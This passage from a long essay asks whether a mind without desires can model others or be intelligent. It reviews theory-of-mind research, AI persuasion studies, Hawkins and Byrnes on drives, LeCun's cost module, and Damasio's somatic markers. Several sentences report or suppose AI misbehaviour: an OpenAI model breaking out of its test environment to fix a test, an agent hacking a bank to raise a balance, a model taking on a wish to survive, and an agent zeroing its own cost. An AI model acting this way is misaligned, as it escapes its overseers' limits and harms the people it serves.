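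But an observer could get the assumption that others are approximately rational from a source other than its own desires. Baker and colleagues wrote it into their model. Infants between six and twelve months old seem to make a similar assumption, since they expect even two-dimensional shapes to take efficient routes to their goals. The shapes look nothing like the infants, which suggests that the assumption is more about efficiency than resemblance. But infants have desires of their own, so this evidence can't show whether an observer without desires could make the same assumption.

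A language model might get the missing assumptions from text. Writers constantly explain what people do by what they want, and a model that predicts text well will learn which explanations they give. These explanations are also behaviour, so the theorem applies to them too, and somebody must still assume that they are mostly right. But a designer can make that assumption for the model. A harder problem is that people don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite research in which the order of questions changed what people said about their own values, so having desires evidently doesn't give someone a stable account even of her own.

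### Understanding a feeling without sharing it

Some people seem to understand feelings they don't share. Psychologists distinguish *cognitive empathy*, working out what someone else thinks or feels, from *affective empathy*, feeling some of it oneself. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* describes an early clinical observation that highly psychopathic people could understand emotional information but did not use it to guide their behaviour. According to a common theory, they have normal cognitive empathy but lack affective empathy, which would explain how they can charm and manipulate others.

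Some evidence fits this theory. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* reports that the correlation between inmates' psychopathy scores and their performance on a test of reading mental states from people's eyes was small (0.09) and not statistically significant. *Dissecting empathy* associates psychopathic traits with difficulty resonating with other people's feelings, and autistic traits with difficulty taking other people's perspective.

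Other evidence counts against a clean separation between cognitive and affective empathy. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses that found significant deficits in both, slightly larger in affective empathy. *The Association Between Theory of Mind, Psychopathic Traits, Borderline Personality Traits* reports that a lack of affective empathy predicted weaker theory of mind in women with substance use disorder. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* notes that the deficit in cognitive empathy also depends on the rater, looking largest when parents or teachers fill in the questionnaire and small or absent when young people rate themselves.

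Psychopathic people may be able to share other people's feelings. *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which they showed less activity than others in areas involved in empathy, but the difference shrank when the researchers told them to empathise.

Brain injuries suggest a different division, between understanding emotions and understanding beliefs. *Autistic traits and positive psychotic experiences modulate the association of psychopathic tendencies* cites studies of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead. The patients had trouble understanding other people's emotions but could still work out their beliefs. This gives simulation theory some support for emotions, since people may need some of their own emotional processes to understand what others feel.

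All of these people had desires. Someone who manipulates others for money, for example, wants the money. The human evidence suggests that a person can understand a feeling without sharing it, at least to some extent, but it can't show whether a mind with no desires could understand desire.

### Tests on machines

Engineers can build an observer that has no stake in what it observes. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues trained a network, ToMnet, to model other agents from their behaviour alone. The agents moved around small grids collecting coloured squares, and they differed in their habits and targets. As *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) explains, ToMnet used an agent's past paths to predict its next action in a new scene. It learned to model random agents, agents that followed fixed algorithms and agents trained by reinforcement learning.

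ToMnet also passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands false beliefs will say that Sally will look for the marble in the basket.

ToMnet is the most direct evidence that a system can model desires without sharing them. To predict an agent that heads for red squares, ToMnet had to represent the agent's preference for red, but it didn't collect squares itself. *Theory of Machine Networks* (2018) quotes Rabinowitz and colleagues' view that a model of another mind should make "little to no reference to the agents' true underlying structure". People predict what their friends will do without estimating the activity of their friends' neurons. If a useful model of a mind doesn't have to copy its workings, the observer has less need to share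 them. However, preferring one coloured square to another is much simpler than most human desires.

Language models have to deal with human wants, at least as people describe them. In 2023 Michal Kosinski tested them on false-belief stories. According to *ToMBench* (2024), he and another team found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 performed remarkably well, which suggested that theory of mind might have emerged without anyone training for it. James Strachan and colleagues published a broader comparison of language models and people in 2024.

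Tomer Ullman replied to Kosinski that trivial changes to the stories made the models fail. For instance, if the basket and the box were made of glass, Sally could see where the marble was and would look in the box. A model that had only learned how such stories usually end would still answer "the basket". *ToMBench* compares this possibility to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues. *FANToM* (2023) likewise concluded from the research of the time that language models had not reached human-level theory of mind.

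Researchers have also looked for beliefs inside the networks, usually by training a simple classifier on a network's internal activity while it reads a story. If the classifier can recover both where the marble is and where Sally thinks it is, the network represents the two separately, which takes more than remembering how the story ends. Researchers can then alter that activity and see whether the model's answers change. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) argues that models do contain such representations.

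Results are still mixed in 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a harder test on which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, two models from 2024, scored only slightly above chance. In another test of beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge, even strong models did worse than people, especially on false beliefs. Researchers are also replacing stories with other tasks. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) uses Schelling points, which are choices that people converge on when they have to coordinate without communicating.

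These failures show that models' understanding of others can be fragile, but not that a lack of desires is the cause. The successes are ambiguous too, because most of the models were trained further after pretraining and might have learned goals from that training. Their scores therefore can't show what a pure text predictor would understand.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Predicting what someone will do is different from responding well to it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others *literal* theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them *functional* theory of mind. They measure adaptation by *regret*, the reward that a player loses by not making the best response to its partner:

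$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(r_t^{*} - r_t\right)$$

Here *r\** is the reward that the best response would earn in round *t*, and *r* is what the player earns.

They had language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player choosing at random would lose about 1 point per round compared with the best response. The researchers also asked each model to predict the opponent's moves, and calculated how a program would have done if it had always played the best reply to those predictions:

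| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round, own moves | Regret per round, best reply to its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| LLAMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

LLAMA-2 predicted the opponent almost perfectly but played only slightly better than chance. LLAMA-3 70B still had a regret of 0.238 when the researchers told it the opponent's actual next move and the payoffs. The distilled reasoning model played well but predicted badly, and it did much worse against some opponents that responded to its own moves. These are old models, but they show that a model can be good at either prediction or adaptation without being good at the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this mismatch the knowing-doing gap.

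Adapting does require a goal, because without one no response is better than another. Against an opponent who always plays rock, a player who wants to win should play paper, but a parent who wants to let a child win should play scissors. The goal can be supplied, though, and the system that makes the predictions doesn't have to hold it. As the last column of the table shows, a program that knew the payoffs and used LLAMA-2's predictions would have lost only 0.048 points per round, though LLAMA-2 itself lost nearly a full point.

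Riemer and colleagues note an argument for building the goal into the predictor. Systems trained to predict and decide together often do better than systems that predict first and decide afterwards, because some errors matter more than others. A driver needs to know whether a pedestrian will step into the road, and has little use for knowing whether she wants coffee or tea. A goal can direct a system's limited capacity towards the predictions that matter. But it may also make other predictions worse, and Riemer and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may lose some predictive ability during training. They accept that prediction alone is enough for some uses, such as advising a person who then decides what to do.

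Winning a game isn't conclusive evidence of theory of mind, since a player might succeed through a general habit without modelling its opponent. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) addresses how to tell whether a language model that plays well is modelling its opponent.

### Persuasion

Persuading someone seems to require anticipating their objections and adapting to answer them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation.

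The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and the AI systems shifted opinions by a further 4.6 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI system by about 21 pence.

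The AI systems' advantage seems to have come mostly from the amount they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

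These results are weak evidence that the AI systems understood the people they talked to, because a long list of facts can persuade readers its author has never met. They are better evidence that persuasion doesn't require a personal incentive. The debaters were competing for prizes of up to £1,000 and earned bonuses for each conversation, while the AI systems were simply prompted to persuade by providing information. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examines whether models can induce beliefs in others by planning and acting. Producing many arguments would help less there, and success would depend more on working out what the other party can see and already believes.

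## Drives and instincts

The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins thinks the structure of the brain can show what a mind without desires could do, although experiments on people can't. He argues that one part of the brain understands the world while other parts make people want to eat, survive and look after their children, and that engineers can copy the first part without the others.

### Hawkins's argument

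Hawkins made his case in an interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Hawkins*:

1. Intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world. In people, this is the work of the neocortex, a sheet of tissue that makes up about 75% of the brain.
2. The desire to live, love for one's children and other such motives come from evolution and depend on other, older parts of the brain.
3. Engineers can build the equivalent of a neocortex without building those other parts.
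4. An intelligent machine will therefore have no drives unless somebody adds them.

Hawkins compares this machine to a map, which can show every route to the station but has no desire to go there.

Hawkins supports the second premise by noting that the hummingbird in his backyard cares for its young. That shows an animal can have drives without being very intelligent, but his conclusion requires that something could be very intelligent without having drives. No animal can serve as an example, because evolution gave all of them drives. He relies instead on his understanding of the mechanism. He says he knows that a computer will never decide to add a new component to its own processor, and he is equally sure about what a neocortex equivalent would not do, although his company had not yet finished building one.

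Fridman objected that a machine without motivation might do nothing. Hawkins largely agreed, saying that a working system needs a physical or virtual body, "some sort of goals" and built-in safeguards. For example, the designers of an intelligent car would have to tell it what matters in driving. So Hawkins denies that intelligence requires drives, but he accepts that a machine can't do anything useful unless it is given a goal.

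Hawkins's account of learning raises more problems for the argument. He says people learn mainly through movement. To get to know a new house, someone has to walk from room to room and open the doors, and a machine might explore the internet by following links. Something has to choose the next door or link, yet Hawkins also says that the machine's equivalent of the neocortex can learn even though it is inert on its own.

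### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, who says Hawkins's writings helped lead him to a similar view, gives a more detailed account of what does the choosing. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain by whether its parts have to learn what they do. The *learning subsystem* includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the brain. Its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules mostly fixed by genes. Byrnes rejects Hawkins's division into old and new brain parts because the earliest vertebrates probably had simple versions of both subsystems.

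A mouse will run from a dark shape expanding overhead, which could be a bird, without having learned that birds are dangerous. Its genes can't link this reaction to a pattern in the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its patterns during the animal's life and the genes can't specify which neurons will store them. The steering subsystem therefore has its own simple visual system.

The same problem is harder to solve for human motives. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague he admires. No innate circuit could recognise an admired colleague. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. One might predict goosebumps and another might predict fleeing. Another predicts *valence*,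 which is how good or bad a thought is overall.

He illustrates the process with a fish swimming home to its cave:

1. The fish reaches a fork and sees the way to a reef where it often feeds. The thought of swimming to the reef replaces the thought of swimming to the cave.
2. The Thought Assessors predict how the steering subsystem will respond to the new thought.
3. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with its own information about hunger, pain and other bodily states, and returns a valence.
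4. If the valence is high, the thought persists and controls the muscles, so the fish turns towards the reef. If it is low, the thought disappears and the earlier one returns.
5. Later signals from the steering subsystem correct the Thought Assessors' predictions.

On this account, a hungry fish and a well-fed one could know exactly the same things about the reef and still turn different ways.

An essay in Asterisk describes some evidence for Byrnes's theory. A 2023 study found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types, which makes sense if those regions evolved detailed instructions and the cortex evolved to learn. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons signal whether a note came closer to the song the bird memorised from its tutor, so an innate drive to copy can use a learned memory. But the essay calls the theory "far from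 validated in its details".

### Which drives a learner might need

Byrnes and Hawkins agree that the cortex has no goals, that drives come from elsewhere in the brain, and that engineers could copy the cortex alone. They disagree about whether that copy would become intelligent without anything to steer its learning. Hawkins imagines it saying, "I'm a learning system. Tell me what you want me to learn." Byrnes thinks a learner that knows nothing probably needs some built-in drives before it can use such an instruction.

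Curiosity is the clearest candidate for a drive that AI systems need. Byrnes points to the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which reinforcement learning systems had great trouble with until researchers gave them a form of curiosity. An experienced system trying to invent a better solar cell might not need this drive, because it would look for new information after learning that information helps. A beginner has not learned this yet. Byrnes therefore thinks developers could probably switch the curiosity drive off later in training, so a system would need it to acquire intelligence but not to use it.

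Curiosity alone might not lead the learner to learn anything useful. Byrnes imagines a system that looks for ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignores people and technology. Human newborns seem to have a mechanism that draws their attention to faces and speech, and he suspects that an artificial learner would need something similar. He presents both drives as plausible but uncertain requirements.

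Byrnes is more confident that intelligence doesn't require social instincts, such as those behind guilt, sympathy and the wish for status. He has known high-functioning sociopaths who understood science, language and other people, and could carry out elaborate plans. Autistic people, people with schizophrenia and a patient without an amygdala also have general intelligence, although their social instincts differ greatly. These cases suggest that no particular social instinct is essential. They are weaker evidence that intelligence is possible without any of them, and Byrnes accepts that the sociopaths had some, since they were more interested in manipulating people than toys.

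Hawkins and Byrnes also disagree about safety. Hawkins expects designers to choose a machine's goals and add safeguards, much as car makers add automatic braking. Byrnes replies that nobody intends to build a cortex by itself, so it doesn't matter whether one would be safe. He expects developers to add whatever drive is easiest to program, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. Such a drive might work well until the machine became able to borrow money or hack into the bank.

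Byrnes also finds a contradiction in Hawkins's book *A Thousand Brains*. Hawkins says "we" are the model in the neocortex, trapped in a body controlled by the old brain while we imagine a better future. But Byrnes argues that if the model has no goals or values, it can't hope for a better future or resent the old brain. He thinks all human motives, including the wish to understand the universe, ultimately come from the steering subsystem.

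### Learning from people who had drives

A baby has to direct its attention, but a language model in pretraining has no control over what it reads. It doesn't need curiosity to find a physics textbook or an instinct to notice language, because the training program supplies text that developers have chosen. Byrnes's argument about beginners therefore doesn't apply directly to the model. Human drives have already filled the role he assigns to the steering subsystem, since curious people investigated the world and wrote down what they found, and other people decided which of their writings to use.

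This means that a system can learn a great deal without drives of its own, but its learning may still depend on people having had them. A machine that had to discover physics without textbooks would be more like Byrnes's beginner.

Training on human text also gives us reason to doubt Hawkins's assurance that a machine will want to live only if somebody makes it want to. A language model learns to imitate writers who want to live, just as it can imitate a blackmailer, and later training could turn one of these imitated motives into a lasting tendency without the developers intending it. Hawkins bases his confidence on knowing how his own design works, but the developers of language models understand much less about what their networks have learned.

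Byrnes doubts that language models will reach general intelligence. He expects developers to move to systems that keep learning as they act, as brains do. Asterisk notes that many AI researchers disagree, and that if they are right, we can learn little about AI safety from Byrnes's model of the brain. The system that translated a 500,000-line program had no copy of the brain's steering subsystem, though any reinforcement learning in its training was a form of steering.

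### Designs with built-in drives

Some researchers have put drives into their designs on purpose. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an agent with a *cost module* that calculates a single number for the agent's discomfort. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that the module has two parts. The *intrinsic cost* is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or the breaking of a built-in rule. The *critic* learns to predict future intrinsic cost. A slide presentation by LeCun (2022) shows how the agent plans. In simplified form, it chooses the actions that give the lowest value of

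$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \bigl[\mathrm{IC}(s_t) + \mathrm{TC}(s_t)\bigr]$$

where *s_t* is the predicted state of the world at step *t*, *IC* is the intrinsic cost and *TC* is the critic's trainable cost.

Suppose a robot with a low battery can go to its charger, which causes 2 units of discomfort, or keep working, which causes 1. The critic predicts 10 more units later if the battery runs out and none if the robot recharges. The total is 11 units for working and 2 for recharging, so the robot recharges, although nobody gave it the goal of finding a charger.

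In extracts that Byrnes quotes in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, LeCun writes that learning must never change the intrinsic cost, because otherwise the agent's behaviour could collapse or drift. An agent that could alter its intrinsic cost might, for example, set it to zero and stop avoiding damage. LeCun also concludes that agents built to his design would inevitably have the equivalent of emotions, with pain corresponding to intrinsic cost and fear to the critic's predictions.

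The agent in LeCun's design uses its drives to choose actions, and a separate part, the world model, predicts what each action would lead to. Meta's V-JEPA learned to predict parts of videos without drives of this kind, so LeCun's design gives no reason to think that prediction requires them.

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, describes a reasoning system called NARS in his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*. NARS can develop lasting goals that nobody built in. People give it *original goals*, which correspond to an animal's innate drives, and it combines these with its beliefs to produce *derived goals*. If it has the goal of making coffee and believes that this requires hot water, it derives the goal of heating water. A derived goal raises NARS's estimate of how desirable the result is, but other goals may lower that estimate. NARS acts only if the final estimate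 is high enough.

NARS handles a derived goal independently of the goal it came from. Suppose an office robot must keep the staff supplied with coffee, and derives the goal of guarding the key to the storeroom. If the staff later switch to tea, the robot may keep guarding the key. Wang calls this *goal alienation*. He thinks it is inevitable in any truly intelligent system, because keeping track of where every goal came from would take too much memory and time. He also thinks it explains why people enjoy games and music for their own sake, even if these activities first served some other purpose.

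If Wang is right, a supplied goal can leave behind something close to a drive, which would undermine Hawkins's claim that designers have to make a special effort to create one. But alienation depends on the system keeping its derived goals after the task is over, and a flight-booking program could delete all of them once it had the ticket. Wang replies that conventional software works this way, and that banning alienation would leave a system that only does what its users literally ask. That seems too strong for short tasks, because a system could find an unexpected way to get the ticket and still delete its derived goals afterwards. Wang's argument applies better to a system that runs for years and has to reuse what it learned on one task in another.

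### A network that needs its digits

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tested whether a simulated bodily need could make a network learn better. Living things keep internal conditions such as temperature within survivable limits, a process called *homeostasis*. Man and colleagues think information becomes meaningful to a system when it bears on the system's survival.

Researchers trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and others to recognise items of clothing. The need concerned the network's *learning rate*, which determines how much its weights change after each image. If the rate is too low, the network learns slowly, and if it is too high, the weights change too much after each example. The digits 5 to 9 could raise the rate and 0 to 4 could lower it, much as coffee and beer have opposite effects on alertness.

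In the settings given as examples, the rate started at 0.005, and the network had a chance to change it after every 100 images:

1. The network guessed which digit it was looking at, for example a 7.
2. Since a 7 raises the rate, the program considered a rate 0.0005 higher.
3. It simulated the network learning from recent images at the current rate and at the higher one.
4. It adopted the higher rate if that version recognised the recent images more accurately, and otherwise left the rate alone.

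Man and colleagues compared these networks with networks whose learning rate stayed constant and with others whose rate drifted at random. They ran each kind 20 times. To make the task harder, they repeatedly swapped the labels of two randomly chosen classes so that, for example, every picture of a 0 was labeled "nine" and every picture of a 9 was labeled "zero".

When the labels never changed, the networks with a constant learning rate were the most accurate. The homeostatic networks were only slightly less accurate with up to about 10 label swaps in each pass through the training images. With 500 swaps, or one every 100 images, the constant-rate networks fell almost to chance, which is 10% for ten classes, while the homeostatic ones continued to improve. In another test, where the number of swaps rose and fell over time, the homeostatic networks had the best average accuracy, though they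 tended to keep a high learning rate when the labels became stable again.

The experiment shows that adjusting the learning rate helps when the task keeps changing. It doesn't show that the need helped, because the program chose between rates by comparing how accurately the network would classify labelled images. An ordinary program could try a higher and a lower rate every 100 images and keep whichever worked better, without giving digits any control over the network. Man and colleagues didn't compare their method with such a program or with Adam, a widely used procedure that adjusts the size of each update.

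The network was also less vulnerable than their description suggests. A person who mistakes beer for coffee still gets the effects of beer, but in the published pseudocode, the change in learning rate depends on the digit the network guessed, not the correct digit. If the network mistook a 2 for a 7, the program might raise the learning rate, as it might for a real 7.

### Whether only living things can have goals

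Some biologists and philosophers would say that a simulated need is not a need at all. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that only living things can have real goals, and that general intelligence is impossible without them:

1. A general intelligence has to choose its own goals and find new uses for things. To stop a leaking ceiling, for example, someone might wrap a cork in a waxed rag and tape it into the hole.
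2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce each use from the others. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight doesn't reveal that its corner can crack a coconut.
3. An algorithm can work only with categories and rules that are already in its program, or with what follows from them.
4. Noticing a new use requires wanting something, and wanting requires needs. Only organisms have needs, because they continually make and repair the parts that keep them alive.
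5. Algorithms therefore cannot become generally intelligent.

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) also argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, whereas algorithms do not.

Roli and colleagues borrow the term "affordance" from Gibson, but their claim about needs conflicts with his view that affordances don't depend on anyone's needs. More importantly, a machine can know what would count as a solution without having needs of its own. If a homeowner wants it to stop a ceiling leak, that goal makes the cork and tape relevant and a bottle of wine irrelevant. The example shows that improvisation requires a goal, but not that the goal must come from the improviser's own needs.

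The claim about fixed categories was more plausible when programmers wrote an AI system's categories by hand. Roli and colleagues concede that an algorithm could work out how to open a coconut if it knew that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. A language model can learn millions of facts like these from text, without anyone listing the possible uses of an engine block. Researchers can test whether it knows enough to improvise well, and the results so far count against a general claim that AI systems can't. The OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test found a way round an obstacle that its developers hadn't planned for.

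Roli and colleagues could answer that every such solution only recombines what was already implicit in the training data. But people's inventions also combine things they already know about, such as cork and tape. Without a way to tell a new combination from true novelty, no achievement by a machine could count against the claim.

They also argue that an AI system has no agency because its inputs entirely determine its outputs, whereas an organism's actions depend partly on its internal history. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replies that a language model also has an internal history, in its trained weights and the text of the current conversation. That answers the point about history, since two models with different training can respond differently to the same request. But having a history doesn't make a language model self-maintaining,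 because people and machines supply its electricity and replace its broken chips.

Current AI systems may therefore lack goals in Roli and colleagues' sense. The researchers accept that algorithms may still achieve "quite impressive and general abilities". But a machine that could repair any leaking ceiling would fail their test for general intelligence if the leaks mattered only to people and not to the machine itself.

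## Emotion and reasoning

An emotion, defined by its function, is an internal state that rapidly changes what a system attends to, values and does. For example, a homeowner who sees water dripping onto her bed usually feels alarm before she has worked out where the water is coming from. The alarm makes her stop what she was doing, look up and go to find a bucket. This definition leaves open whether the state also feels like anything.

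Engineers could in principle build emotional states into a machine, and they would have to if reasoning depended on them. Damasio has argued since the 1990s that people need them to make sound decisions. His evidence comes mainly from patients whose emotional responses weakened after brain damage, though they still did well on intelligence tests.

### Damasio's patients

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had a good job until surgeons removed a brain tumour and some damaged tissue from behind his forehead. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, but he could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort some papers. His employer dismissed him, and he lost his savings in a business venture his friends had warned him against. In the laboratory, he could think of several ways to handle an awkward social situation and predict what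 each would lead to, but he said he still wouldn't know what to do.

Another patient with similar damage spent almost half an hour choosing between two dates for his next appointment. He went through his other engagements and even the likely weather. When Damasio suggested the second date, the patient agreed at once.

Damasio's explanation is the *somatic marker hypothesis*, named after the Greek word for body:

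1. An experience such as losing money to a charming business partner changes the body, for example by tightening the stomach.
2. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which these patients had damaged, learns to associate that kind of situation with the bodily change.
3. When a similar situation comes up, the brain triggers the same change again.
4. The resulting "gut feeling" marks an option as bad or good, so the person has fewer options left to think through.

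*Unconscious knowledge* explains that the third step often bypasses the body. In what Damasio calls the *as-if body loop*, the brain responds as if the stomach had tightened. He also thought markers could produce action without deliberation. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* quotes an example from his book in which a squirrel sees a cat, gets a jolt from its body and runs.

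### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues designed a card game to reproduce these patients' difficulties in the laboratory. According to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*, players start with $2,000 and draw 100 cards from four decks, trying to make as much money as they can. Every card wins something, but some also carry a loss. The players don't know the payoffs, which in the standard version are:

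| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players tried all four decks, at first preferred A and B for their larger wins, and gradually moved to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to A and B.

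Bechara and his colleagues also measured how much the players sweated, using how well their skin conducted electricity. Both groups sweated after they won or lost. As the game went on, healthy players also began to sweat before they drew a card, especially from deck A or B, but the patients did not.

In a version published in 1997, the researchers periodically stopped the game to ask players what they knew about it and how they felt. The ten healthy players began to sweat before risky draws, and to avoid them, when they still couldn't say that anything was wrong with those decks. Three of the ten never understood how the game worked but still chose well, while three of the six patients understood it and still chose badly.

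### What the players knew

According to *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, Tiago Maia and James McClelland suspected that the original questions were too vague to reveal everything the healthy players knew. They wrote a questionnaire that asked players to rate each deck, give reasons, and estimate the deck's average result and the number of losses in ten cards. In their 2004 experiment, players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, often quite early in the game. Conscious knowledge could therefore explain the good choices without unconscious bodily signals.

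The sweating could also be a response to the size of the stakes, since a loss of $1,250 is alarming whether or not the deck is bad overall. In 2002 Sabrina Tomb and her colleagues changed the payoffs so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players still came to prefer the good decks, but sweated more before drawing from them. This suggests that the skin response reflected the size of the stakes and was not a warning about bad decks.

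Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found another possible reason for the patients' bad choices. In the standard game, decks A and B look best at first because their big losses come later, so players have to learn to prefer them and then reverse that preference. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage chose about as well as healthy people. Their problem may therefore have been in changing a preference they had already learned, whether or not a bodily signal was involved.

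Barnaby Dunn and his colleagues reviewed the research in 2006. They considered the hypothesis an elegant account of how emotion influences decisions, but found little good evidence that feedback from the body causes people to choose well, and concluded that it needed more support to remain tenable. Another problem is that healthy players vary a great deal in their strategies, and many prefer the decks where losses are rare. Later assessments are divided. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* reports that defenders consider none of the criticisms fatal and cite other kinds of evidence. It adds that some critics wrongly assume that markers must be unconscious or replace reasoning. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* is more critical and treats the hypothesis as a weakened version of a nineteenth-century theory that emotional feelings come from the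 body.

The as-if loop protects Damasio's hypothesis from some of these objections, because a marker that bypasses the body need not produce a skin response. It also makes the hypothesis harder to test. And it weakens the case that a machine would need a body, since if a signal inside the brain can serve the same function as a tight stomach, a number inside a computer might too.

Even if Damasio is right about the gambling task, the task concerns deciding more than inferring. The three patients who understood the game drew the correct conclusion from the evidence but failed to act on it. Elliot, too, could predict the outcome of each course of action. A program that kept a running average for each deck would soon show that C and D pay better, and one more line of code could make it choose them. That line would express a preference for more money over less, which the program's author could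 supply.

### Interrupting and stopping

The patient who couldn't settle on an appointment could reason about the two dates but had trouble stopping. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had argued in 1967 that any reasoner with limited time and many needs has to solve this problem. His paper *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* considers a system that can attend to only one thing at a time while the world keeps changing. The system has to drop a task when something more urgent happens, as a driver drops a conversation when a child runs into the road. It also has to stop working on a task when the result is good enough, the time has run out or its attempts keep failing. Simon identified emotion mainly with the first mechanism, the interrupt.

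A rule for stopping can save a lot of effort. Suppose someone is looking for a flat, and each one she views is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100. If she views 100 flats and can take any of them, the best will score about 99 on average. If she takes the first that scores over 80, she will view only five on average, and the one she takes will average 90.

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa made a related argument about relevance in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987). A person has countless beliefs, and logic doesn't determine which are worth considering, just as it doesn't determine which step to take next in a proof. De Sousa proposed that emotions limit the search by making a few things stand out. For example, a jealous man wonders where his wife was at six o'clock and forgets about his tax return. The example also shows that an emotion can narrow the search to the wrong things.

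Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that the real question was whether machines could be intelligent without emotions. In *The Emotion Machine* (2006), he described each emotional state as a different way of thinking that switches some mental resources on and others off. Anger, for instance, might make a person faster and more determined while turning off some of her caution.

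These arguments show that certain jobs need doing, but ordinary computers already do several of them. Many machines have a timer that restarts them if a program gets stuck. When data arrives from a network, a signal makes the processor suspend its current program, run a short routine and then resume where it left off. Nobody would call this interruption fear. Fear also narrows attention, makes risks count for more in every decision, prepares the muscles to run and persists after whatever caused it has stopped. Evolution combined all these effects in one state, but an engineer could build the ones a machine needs and leave out the rest.

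Someone could reply by defining emotion as any mechanism that sets priorities for a whole system, whatever it is made of. A sufficiently complex machine would then need emotions, but only because the definition is broad enough to include its scheduling software.

Simon's argument also depends on the system having several needs, some of which can become urgent while it is busy with others. The weather model has one calculation to complete and no reason to interrupt it. When a language model is answering a question, people can decide when it should stop. The argument is much more relevant to a robot or an agent that runs for months, because it must decide for itself whether a fire alarm matters more than the work in progress. To rank the alarm above the work, it must already prefer some outcomes to others. So on Simon's account, a system needs emotions to manage its goals, which means that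 one without goals doesn't need them.

### Emotions as value functions

In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), the OpenAI co-founder compared emotions to "some kind of a value function thing". In reinforcement learning, a *value function* estimates how much reward a system can expect from its present situation. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing can tell at once that she has made a mistake, without waiting to lose the game.

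If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value of a half-finished solution is the probability that it will end in a correct answer:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r \mid s_t\,\right], \qquad \delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

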